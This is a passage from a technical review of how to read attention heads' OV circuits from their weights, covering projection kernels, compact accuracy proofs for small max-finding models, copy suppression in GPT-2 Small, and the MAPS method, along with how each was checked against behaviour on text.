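The last summary drops the singular values and keeps only the 64-dimensional subspace that the head writes to. It comes from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They pass the columns of $W_O$ through the final LayerNorm and build the matrix $P$ that projects vectors onto the subspace these columns span. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $\bar u$ is the average over the vocabulary, the token's score is

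$$\left\lVert\, P\, \frac{u_t - \bar u}{\lVert u_t - \bar u \rVert} \,\right\rVert$$

A score of 1 means that the centred vector lies entirely inside the subspace, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to the subspace. A random direction in GPT-2 Small would score about 0.29, the square root of 64/768. Each vector is scaled to length 1, so a token does not score higher just because its vector is long.

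In GPT-2 Small, the top tokens for head 6 in layer 10 were largely political. Those for a head in layer 9 were personal pronouns, and those for one in layer 8 were punctuation such as "?" and "!". Heads in early layers were harder to interpret. However, the score doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers a token, or which source tokens trigger the effect. It also works only when the subspace is small. The head in the three-token model can write in all three dimensions, so every token would get the highest possible score.

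Yamagiwa and colleagues tried to check whether the political head makes political words more likely. They ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, converted each head's output to token probabilities and aggregated them. They found no meaningful pattern, which they attribute to most contexts being unrelated to a head's top tokens. Prompts designed for each head might reveal one, but for now the political label describes only the directions the head can write in, not its effect on the model's predictions.

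The same subspaces also allow a comparison between heads. If $P$ and $P'$ project onto two subspaces of dimension $m$, the projection kernel is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \mathrm{tr}(P P') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, taken from the closest pair of directions outwards. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have a kernel of 1. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, the average is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. Comparing the space one head writes to with the space a later head's $W_V$ reads from then gives a measure of how much the second could pick up from the first. The result doesn't depend on $\Gamma$, since $\Gamma$ changes the columns of $W_O$ but not their span.

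Elhage and colleagues had measured composition by multiplying the two heads' matrices and dividing the overall size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Directions with large singular values dominate that score, whereas the projection kernel weights all 64 directions equally. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures by using each to rank 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, then checking whether high-ranking pairs contained the 36 heads with known roles in the task of choosing between two names. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the older composition score 0.265.

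It did worst on the pairing that matters most for OV circuits, in which one head's output feeds another's values. It scored 0.289, while two general-purpose similarity measures scored 0.409 and 0.428. It also wasn't the best measure for that pairing in BLOOM-560M or Qwen2-0.5B. The benchmark may partly explain these results, because it rewards any pair that contains known heads, whether or not the two exchange information through values.

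The kernel led to one discovery, about head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Many earlier heads write to directions that this head's values read, and many later heads read the directions it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that the head passes information along at a single position, and confirmed from its attention patterns that it attends almost entirely to the current token. They haven't yet separated its contribution from what the residual stream carries forward anyway. The method also needs changes for many recent models, in which several heads share one value matrix and so tie when ranked by what they read.

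## When does the reconstruction explain a whole model?

These summaries don't show how much of a model's behaviour a head accounts for. That is easiest to work out in a model small enough to write down in full, with few enough inputs to test every one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a 64-token vocabulary and one attention head, with no MLP, normalisation or biases. The residual stream and the head both have 32 dimensions. Training covered less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, and the models average 99.92% accuracy over the full set of sequences.

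### The largest of four numbers

Like GPT-2, the models add a learned position vector $p_j$ to each token's embedding $e_{t_j}$. Let $\bar p$ be the average position vector, with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ as before. The logits at the fourth and last position are

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} A_j \Big[\underbrace{W_U W_{OV}\,(e_{t_j}+\bar p)}_{\text{OV, token}} + \underbrace{W_U W_{OV}\,(p_j-\bar p)}_{\text{OV, position}}\Big] + \underbrace{W_U\,(e_{t_4}+p_4)}_{\text{direct path}}$$

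The attention scores that determine $A_j$ also split into a part that depends on the attended token and a part that depends on its position. The direct path always starts at the fourth position, so its position vector never changes and can stay with the token.

The token part of the attention scores is almost a rank-one matrix, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the second. Whatever the final token is, the score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the attended number. After the softmax, a number gets $e^{1.236} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. Position hardly matters, since setting the position part of the scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

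In the OV table, the diagonal entry is the largest in its column for tokens above about 6.6. The other entries are 21.68 lower on average. (Gross and colleagues put source tokens along the rows, so in their paper the diagonal entry is the largest in its row.) The head doesn't copy the smallest numbers reliably, but only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7. The direct path's entries, which have an average size of 2.54, mostly raise the logits of larger numbers, whatever the current token is, and have little effect on accuracy.

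So the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. The averages also show that this account is weakest when the other three numbers are all one less than the largest. If the largest number is 40, one other is 39 and the rest are far smaller, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and leads 39 by about 12 logits. With three 39s, 40 gets only 53% and leads by about 1.5 logits, and a difference of that size between two direct-path entries could reverse the answer. But only 252 sequences have this pattern, which helps explain why the direct path reduces accuracy so little.

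### Turning the account into a guarantee

An account built on averages can hide failures, so Gross and colleagues turned theirs into proofs. In each proof, a program computes a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the model's true accuracy is at least that number. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. A program can skip cases only if something known about the model covers them, so a short proof that guarantees high accuracy is evidence of understanding.

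The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding at all.

The next proof splits the logits into the three paths and checks only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the final one and one other. These are enough because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of other tokens can't make the result worse than copies of the worst one among them would. The proof also assumes the least favourable order. These simplifications cut the work by a factor of about four million and lower the guarantee to 0.9531. For models that pick the largest number from longer lists of 20, the method guarantees 88.4% in under two minutes, while trying every sequence would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

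The OV table alone would guarantee nothing. If the program allowed the worst possible attention pattern, the head could place no attention on the largest number, and the bound would be zero.

Shorter proofs check only pairs of tokens. They group all numbers that are at least a chosen gap below the largest, and assume the worst attention and the worst OV column in that group, even if these belong to different tokens. The program counts a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number falls inside the gap. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

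| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Check three tokens at a time | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ |
| Check pairs | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Pairs, without separating out averages | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Pairs, low-rank attention scores | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Pairs, low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ |
| Pairs, both low-rank | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ |
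| Pairs, attention error bounded factor by factor | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |
| Pairs, direct path bounded by singular values only | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |

The fourth row shows that the guarantee halves when the OV term and the direct path are bounded separately. Suppose one term is 10 in one case and 0 in another, while a second term is −10 and 0. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. To avoid this, the program moves the predictable part of one term into the other before looking for the worst case. The direct path's bias towards large numbers is nearly the same for every current token, so the program first adds the average bias to the OV columns, then makes a worst-case allowance only for what remains. It treats attention in a similar way.

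Bounding the direct path by its singular values alone is far worse. This bound lets two entries in a column differ by up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest singular value. In a 64 by 64 table with 2.54 in every cell, no two entries differ, but the largest singular value is $64 \times 2.54 \approx 163$, so the bound allows a difference of 230, far more than the OV diagonal's average lead of 21.68. The guarantee from this bound covers about 57 of 16.8 million sequences. Exactly 57 sequences repeat a single number above 6 four times, so the proof presumably covers little else.

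The low-rank shortcuts save almost no operations at this size, but they make some parts of the computation grow more slowly with vocabulary size. The OV table does not benefit, because every proof that checks pairs still requires multiplying it out in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation, and attribute this partly to not understanding how the head copies 64 tokens through 32 dimensions. A high copying score would not help, because the proof requires knowing which columns copy.

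Some evidence suggests that the guarantees measure how well an explanation fits. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention scores were closer to rank one. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

### Small errors that multiply

The attention scores are a product of four matrices: the embeddings on the query side, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings on the key side. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each, which left four matrices that look like noise. In one model, the product of these leftovers changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, before the scores are divided by $\sqrt{32}$, increasing the attended number by one changes the score by about 7. The leftovers are therefore harmless, but this is difficult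 to show without multiplying them out.

| How the program bounds the leftover | Largest difference it must allow |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular value of each factor, multiplied together | 43 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) of each factor, multiplied together | 2,732 |

A bound of 43 allows noise to outweigh a lead of six steps, and a bound of 2,732 allows it to outweigh any lead possible in this vocabulary. The bounds grow because each is calculated as if the worst direction coming out of one matrix were also the worst direction going into the next.

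In practice the errors mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues filled the four matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference averaged only 1.31. But this doesn't prove that the errors cancel for the actual matrices, which a guarantee requires. They found a better method, which tracks differences between entries instead of overall sizes and lowers the bound to 5.67. Applying this method through all the factors without multiplying any of them together raises the bound to 97. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

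### Two heads that work only as a sum

The models that find a maximum have one head, so that head's table and attention pattern describe everything except the direct path. Adhikari's six-name models for indirect object identification needed two heads to single out the name that appears only once in the prompt.

Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the right and wrong names. The first head writes mainly along the sum of the two directions, and the second mainly along the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. In round numbers, the first might add $(3, 3)$ to the logits of the right and wrong names and the second $(3, -3)$. The wrong name's contributions cancel, leaving a total of $(6, 0)$.

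On its own, the first head looks like the single head that fails. It has a copying score of 1 and raises the wrong name as much as the right one. It can still be useful, because it raises both names above the four that aren't in the prompt. The second head separates the two names, but its copying score of 0.55 doesn't show this. The two heads' roles also overlap, since the second head writes partly along the sum.

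The second head's attention is harder to interpret than its average suggests. On average, it gives half its attention to the last name in the prompt and most of the rest to the name that appears only once. Adhikari takes this to mean that the head finds the right tokens. But the query comes from the marker token that ends every prompt, and in a one-layer model each key depends only on its own token and position. The head must therefore divide its attention between the first two names in the same ratio for "John Mary Mary" as for "John Mary John", although the answers differ.

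The averages could still arise if the head prefers some names to others. It could attend mostly to the preferred name whether or not that name is repeated, focusing on the later mention if it is and the only mention if it isn't. The position term of the OV circuit would then have to supply much of the difference in output between the two cases. This would fit another of Adhikari's results, that a model trained without position vectors reached only about 70% accuracy.

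Heads may therefore have to be summed before they are interpreted. If two heads always attend to the same places, their tables can be added directly. These two heads don't always do so, so one has to weight each head's columns by its attention in a given prompt and then add the results, including the position terms.

Even that isn't enough when one head takes another's output as input. Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, which performed about as well. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from the value input lowered accuracy by about 93%, and subtracting it from the key input lowered accuracy by about 27%.

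### Towards larger models

Adding an MLP changes which reconstruction is useful. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer models that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Attention is fixed at one half for each number, and almost all of the useful output passes through the MLP. Multiplying the OV circuit by the unembedding would therefore miss most of what the model does. Multiplying it on the left by the MLP's input matrix instead shows what each number contributes to each neuron.

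Yip and colleagues found that the neurons act like the rectangles in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without trying every pair of numbers.

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks without attention that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from two earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

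For all these proofs, someone had to work out the argument by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features shared across a model's layers. The proof bounds the dictionary's error layer by layer, multiplying the previous bound by the most that the layer could stretch any difference between two inputs, then adding the new error. In TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, this gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the full model. The method does not yet fully handle attention and normalisation, so it cannot yet certify a head's OV circuit in a language model.

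In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked replacement networks instead of proving accuracy. They bounded how much sparse dictionaries for GPT-2 can differ from the layers they replace when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. They checked each layer separately, using a range of inputs built from sampled activations, because current verification programs can't handle the whole model. Carrying the range through the attention layers is possible, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful.

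Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates that assume errors behave typically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops such estimates for MLPs with random weights. Such estimates are still difficult for trained MLPs, because their weights contain structure that an estimate has to separate from the noise. Finding that structure probably requires access to the training process as well as the finished weights.

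## Does the reconstruction predict what heads do in real language models?

GPT-2 Small is far too large for proofs of this kind, but researchers can still use a head's weights to predict what it does and check the prediction on text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for heads that copy names.

### The name-mover heads

Wang et al. (2022) studied the task of choosing between two names in a sentence, where the right name is the one that appears only once. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output (the part that doesn't pass through other heads), one head at a time, with its contribution on a matching prompt containing three unrelated names. For three heads in layers 9 and 10, this sharply reduced the right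 name's lead. From the last token of the prompt, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this on 1,000 samples. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, and checked whether the name had one of the five highest logits. It did in more than 95% of samples for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A random ranking of the vocabulary would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries.

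Two other heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, reduce the correct name's lead. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the test, these heads scored 98%, while an average head scored 12%. They therefore lower the logits of names as reliably as the name movers raise them.

This test could easily have failed, because a head can favor the right name without copying it, for example by making the other name less likely. Such a head would have passed the first stage but scored badly on the second. The test covers only names, though, and a head that copies names may do something different with other words.

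### L10H7 in the weights and on text

L10H7 is the suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied, and they call its main function copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

If this is right, the diagonal of the head's expanded OV matrix should be strongly negative. McDougall and colleagues built this matrix from effective embeddings and ranked the entries in each column. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, this would happen by chance for about 0.02% of tokens. For 98.86% of tokens, the token's own logit is in the lowest 5% of the column.

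They then ran the model on OpenWebText and collected every pair of source and destination tokens where L10H7's attention was above 10%. For each pair, they used direct logit attribution to measure how the head's output from that source alone affected the logits. In 78.24% of cases, the source token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

The two percentages are close, but the first counts each vocabulary token once, while the second counts every strongly attended occurrence and so gives common words more weight. A single token could pass in the table and fail on text, or the reverse, without changing either figure much. Still, the comparison shows that the suppression usually persists after ten earlier layers have added to the source vector.

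The top-ten criterion also counts pairs in which the head suppressed another token more than the source token, which happened in 42.00% of pairs. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the source token, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another word with the same root. For instance, attending to "prisons" lowered "prison" most. This is partly because related words have similar unembedding vectors, but the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.520. McDougall and colleagues suspect that the head suppresses a word together with related words. If the 42.00% and the 78.24% describe the same sample, the source token was the most suppressed in only about 36% of pairs.

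Copy suppression also requires the head to attend to the token being predicted. McDougall and colleagues tested this from the weights, using each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and effective embeddings as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the key for the same token had the highest attention score.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

A head that suppresses most tokens it attends to might still do other things that matter more. To test this, McDougall and colleagues deleted every part of L10H7's output that copy suppression doesn't account for and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They focused on what the head writes directly to the logits. Removing this direct effect raised the loss by about 0.010, while removing the head's effects through later components raised it by only about 0.002.

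The procedure works as follows at each destination:

1. Split the head's output into one vector for each source token, scaled by the attention the head actually pays to it.
2. For each of these vectors, keep only the part along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowers that token's logit. This is the OV restriction.
3. Rank the source tokens by how strongly the residual stream already predicts them as the next token. Keep the contributions from the top 5% and replace the others with their averages. This is the QK restriction.
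4. Compute the model's predictions with this reduced output in place of the original.

They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $\bar D_{\text{restricted}}$ be the average divergence from the original predictions after these steps, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean. Then

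$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

With both restrictions, the result on OpenWebText was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

This measure makes a partial explanation look more complete than it is. If $\delta$ is a small change to the logits and $\pi$ is the original distribution, then

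$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\delta)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the change. An account that got exactly half of every logit change right would leave a quarter of the divergence and score 75%. Taking the square root of the unexplained share gives the typical size of the error that remains, relative to removing the head:

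| Restriction | Effect explained | Approximate remaining error in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% | 22% |
| OV only | 81.1% | 43% |
| Both | 76.9% | 48% |

Even so, the OV result is impressive. The head can write in 64 dimensions, but the restriction keeps only one component of its output for each source token, along a direction known in advance. These components still reproduce more than half of the head's typical effect on the logits. Part of the reason may be that lowering the logit for "prisons" along its unembedding vector also lowers the logit for "prison".

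The ablation tests the description of the head more than the table itself, because steps 1 and 2 start from the vectors the head actually wrote and never replace them with the table's entries. A stricter version would replace those vectors with the table's columns and check whether the predictions stayed the same.

The 95.2% likewise doesn't measure how well anyone could predict the head's attention, because step 1 keeps the real attention weights. In a separate test, McDougall and colleagues left the OV circuit unchanged and recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the figure to 61%, so L10H7's attention is considerably less well understood than its output.

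### Other ways to score the explanation

McDougall and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the change in loss instead of KL divergence. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when the changes are taken as absolute values. The net figure is higher because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

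They attribute the 45% to the many cases where the head isn't very useful. In the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss, the figure was 73.3%. Another reason may be that, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits, while the loss changes in proportion to it. An account with a 48% error should therefore explain roughly 52% of the absolute change in loss, which is fairly close to 45% and suggests that the two scores disagree less than they seem to.

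A more serious problem is that the same procedure works fairly well on heads that do something else. When McDougall and colleagues applied the OV and QK ablations to other heads in the last three layers, they recovered more than 50% of the KL divergence for many of them. L10H7 scored highest, but an explanation designed for it shouldn't fit so many others that well. This is probably because changing the logit of an improbable token has almost no effect on the KL divergence. The QK restriction keeps the sources to which the model already assigns high probability, so it may preserve most of what any late head can do to the output. The 76.9% is therefore best compared with the scores of those other heads rather than with zero.

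In the published version of the study, McDougall and colleagues also found heads that suppress predicted tokens in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, but the direct effects of these heads on the logits are much smaller than in GPT-2 Small. The larger models may spread the suppression over more heads. On the two-name task, Llama-2 has no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it, so the mechanism from GPT-2 Small doesn't seem to carry over.

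### Scoring every head in a model

Studying one head in this much detail takes a lot of work. Elhelo and Geva developed a cheaper method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), that scores every head in a model on a list of relations. They used 20 relations, including country to capital, verb to past tense, word to first letter and English to Spanish, and applied them to six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each relation $R$ has a set $D_R$ of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris". With source tokens in the columns of the table $M$, a head's score is

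$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_{:,s})\,\big]$$

It is the share of pairs whose target is among the $k$ highest entries in the source's column of $M$. The test for suppression uses the highest entries of $-M$ instead.

For GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and the Pythia models, Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying, which they wanted to test more strictly. For the Llama-3.1 models, they used 25 for most relations and 3 for copying, because Llama's vocabulary is more than twice as large and often has many tokens for one concept, including translations, which can fill several of the top places.

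A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. This threshold is low, since a head needs only seven correct capitals for the 45 countries in the Llama set. The best head in Llama-3.1 8B gets 22 of the 45 right, a score of 49%, while the best in Pythia-12B scores 97%.

To check whether a matrix could pass the threshold by chance, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as those of the real OV matrices. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

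Comparing a head with random matrices does not rule out the possibility that it scores well on a relation only because it copies. Random matrices send each token in an arbitrary direction, so they do not systematically favour related words. A copying head writes roughly along the source token's unembedding vector, which also raises the logits of tokens with similar vectors. It could therefore put "bigger" in the top ten for "big" without doing anything specific to comparatives. L10H7 shows the same side effect with the sign reversed when it lowers "prison" after attending to "prisons". In GPT-2 Medium, many heads known for copying names also passed the threshold for country to capital and country to language. These heads may have several functions, or one function whose side effects look like others. Scoring a pure copier in the same way would help to distinguish these possibilities.

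### Comparing the scores with the heads' outputs

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on four templates, such as "This is a document about England". At the last token of the source word ("England"), they multiplied each head's output by the unembedding and checked whether the target ("London") was among the top $k$ tokens. The share of pairs that passed was the head's second score, measured on text. They correlated the two scores across all the heads in a model.

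They did this in two ways. In one, they forced the head under study to attend only to the source word's own position. In the other, they let it attend wherever it normally would. These are some of the correlations for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Attention forced onto the source | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
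| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Job to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With forced attention, 16 of the 19 testable relations in this model have correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. Because the real source vectors include the output of all earlier layers, this is good evidence that a table built from isolated tokens contains information about deep heads.

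The two weakest correlations, for product to company and job to workplace, may be partly due to a lack of heads that implement these relations. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head scores only 0.18 for product to company and 0.10 for job to workplace, so there is little variation to predict. In GPT-2 XL, where the best head for product to company scores 0.65, the correlation is 0.96. A lack of heads can't be the whole explanation, because the best head for homophones in Llama-3.1 8B scores just 0.08 and the correlation for that relation is still 0.85.

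A high correlation also doesn't mean the two scores are close, since it would be perfect even if every head's score on text were exactly half its score from the weights. Because most heads score near zero for a given relation, a few strong heads can largely determine the correlation. The correlations support using MAPS to rank heads, but they don't show that a head scoring 0.5 will promote the right target half the time.

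### Removing the heads that score highest

If the highest-scoring heads matter for a relation, removing them should lower the model's accuracy on tasks that use the relation. Elhelo and Geva tested this with prompts like "The capital of France is", adding a few worked examples for some relations. They set the outputs of the top heads to zero at the last position and measured accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, five times.

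| Model and task | Heads removed | Original accuracy | Top heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-12B, word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
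| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, name copying | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The results for capitals are striking, especially in Llama-3.1 8B, where 19 of about a thousand heads account for most of the accuracy. Removing the same heads hardly affected other tasks of similar difficulty, so the heads weren't important for everything.

Random heads are a weak comparison, though, because they can come from any layer, while the heads that MAPS finds are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer test. The tests on other tasks partly make up for this, but Elhelo and Geva chose only tasks whose own heads overlapped little with the removed ones, so side effects were more likely to be small. Some were large anyway. Removing the first-letter heads from Llama-3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on the comparison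 tasks from 0.96 to 0.67.

Many of the removed heads also fall below the 15% threshold. In Pythia-12B, the experiment removed 75 heads for the country-to-capital relation, but only 31 heads pass the threshold. The drop to zero therefore depends on many weaker heads as well as the few that clearly implement the relation.

For 9 of the 11 relations tested in Llama-3.1 8B, removing the top-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, and more than it lowered accuracy on the comparison tasks. Removing them did no harm for the other two relations. The best noun-to-pronoun head scores 0.57, which is strong for this model, but removing the top 35 heads still left accuracy at 0.98. Other heads or the MLPs can evidently produce the right pronoun, at least on these prompts. A high score in the weights therefore often, but not always, identifies heads that the model relies on.

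### Automatic descriptions

A fixed list of relations misses anything not on it, so Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to describe each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. For each head, they gave it the 30 tokens on which the head acts most strongly and the five highest entries in each token's column, and asked it to describe any pattern or report that there was none.

It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. One Pythia head maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "Napoleon" to "1800". A third completes word fragments, turning "inhib" into "inhibition".

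Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 of the heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its mistakes, or about 17% of all the heads checked, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the same rate holds for the rest, people would find a pattern in roughly half of the heads rather than 62%.

The students compared the descriptions with the tables, not with the heads' behaviour on text. Their judgments show that the tables are often readable. It would take a separate test to find out whether a head that maps "Roosevelt" to "1943" ever contributes a date to a real prediction.

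### Where context changes the result

Switching from forced to normal attention changes only where the head under study attends. The fall in correlation from 0.67 to 0.36 for last letters must therefore come from the head attending to other positions, such as "document" in the template. Each column of the table could still be correct. The correlation falls more in the Pythia and GPT-2 models, for example from 0.88 to 0.45 for plain copying in Pythia-6.9B.

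An individual head's behavior can vary even more from one prompt to another. L8H11 in GPT-2 Small scores 0.88 for name copying when measured from its weights. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the right name in 23% of cases. On a prompt with worked examples, "John-> John; Donna-> Donna;", followed by another name and an arrow, it did so in 92%. The OV matrix is the same in both cases, so the difference presumably comes mainly from how much the head attends to the name.

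MAPS doesn't take attention into account, so it finds heads that can copy names whether or not a particular task uses them. In GPT-2 Small, it found all three name movers and both heads that make names less likely. It also found 21 other name copiers, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as heads that take over when the name movers are removed. For name copiers that weren't on any of their lists, the scores from the weights and the scores from text had a correlation of 0.94 when the heads were made to attend to the name.

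The L10H7 study largely avoids this problem because it measures each source's contribution separately and includes only sources that receive more than 10% of the attention. A similar test of MAPS could compare a head's whole output with the sum of its table columns, weighted by the head's real attention. Any remaining difference would come from the source vectors, the normalisation or the biases.

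Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, separate these causes in a different way. They average each head's behaviour over a corpus for every type of token, and use the averages to predict what the head should write. The departure from this prediction has one part that comes from unusual attention and another that comes from unusual values. For a single source with attention $A$ and value $v$, and averages $\bar A$ and $\bar v$, the split can be written as

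$$A v - \bar A\,\bar v = (A - \bar A)\,\bar v + A\,(v - \bar v)$$

Only the second part is a problem for an OV table, which gives a token the same column in every text.

Context matters more as training progresses. Adler and colleagues found that early in training, they could replace every attention head in Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters with its average behaviour and the loss on real text stayed about the same. The replacement began to increase the loss at around the time induction heads appear, and the increase then grew. In the trained models, the heads that depart most from their averages are the ones whose tables most need checking on text, and they include many heads already known to use information from the prompt. A small departure doesn't fully confirm a head's table either, because the averages come from running the model and not from its embeddings.

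### Testing heads on separate evidence

A test adds little if it repeats the measurement that picked out the head. Wang and colleagues chose the name movers by their effect on the output and tested them through the weights, so the two steps have little in common except the names. L10H7 first attracted attention because of how it treats names, but the 84.70% and 78.24% figures come from the whole vocabulary and from ordinary web text, so they are further removed from the original evidence than the name mover test was.

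McDougall and colleagues also worked from weights to behaviour, using only the weights of GPT-2 Medium to score every head on whether it attends to the token that the model is predicting. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lowered the model's prediction of the right name in the two-name task. This supports the account of copy suppression in a second model, but it tests the QK circuit, not the OV table.

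MAPS also picks heads from the weights and tests them by running the model, but it uses the same word pairs and the same $k$ both times. A head that happens to work for the 45 countries in the list will score well in both steps. The test on multi-token names is more convincing on this point, since it uses new words and the correlations mostly held up.

Dahiya and Blondin kept head selection and testing further apart in their study of early Pythia models, which prefer the repeated name. They replaced each head's output and kept the heads whose replacement made the model favour the correct name more. In the official 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed this filter. They ranked those heads on a second set of prompts, fixed the final selection, and ran the main tests on prompts with new names and new sentence templates. A head could pass the selection without copying, for example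 by favouring the repeated name for some unrelated reason.

To test for copying, they replaced only the value vectors that the selected heads read at the repeated name's first mention, using vectors from a prompt with the other name in that position. If the heads copy, their output should follow the new name, and it did in all four models tested. The correct name's lead over the highest-scoring alternative, either the repeated name or one that wasn't in the prompt, grew by 0.97 logits in the official 160-million-parameter model and by 0.21 in the 1-billion-parameter one.

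The swap leaves the text, queries and keys unchanged, so its effect must start in the OV circuit. But the value vectors come from a run of the model, and a table built from embeddings might not have identified the same heads. One could test this by choosing copying heads from their tables on one set of names, then swapping those heads' values on another set.

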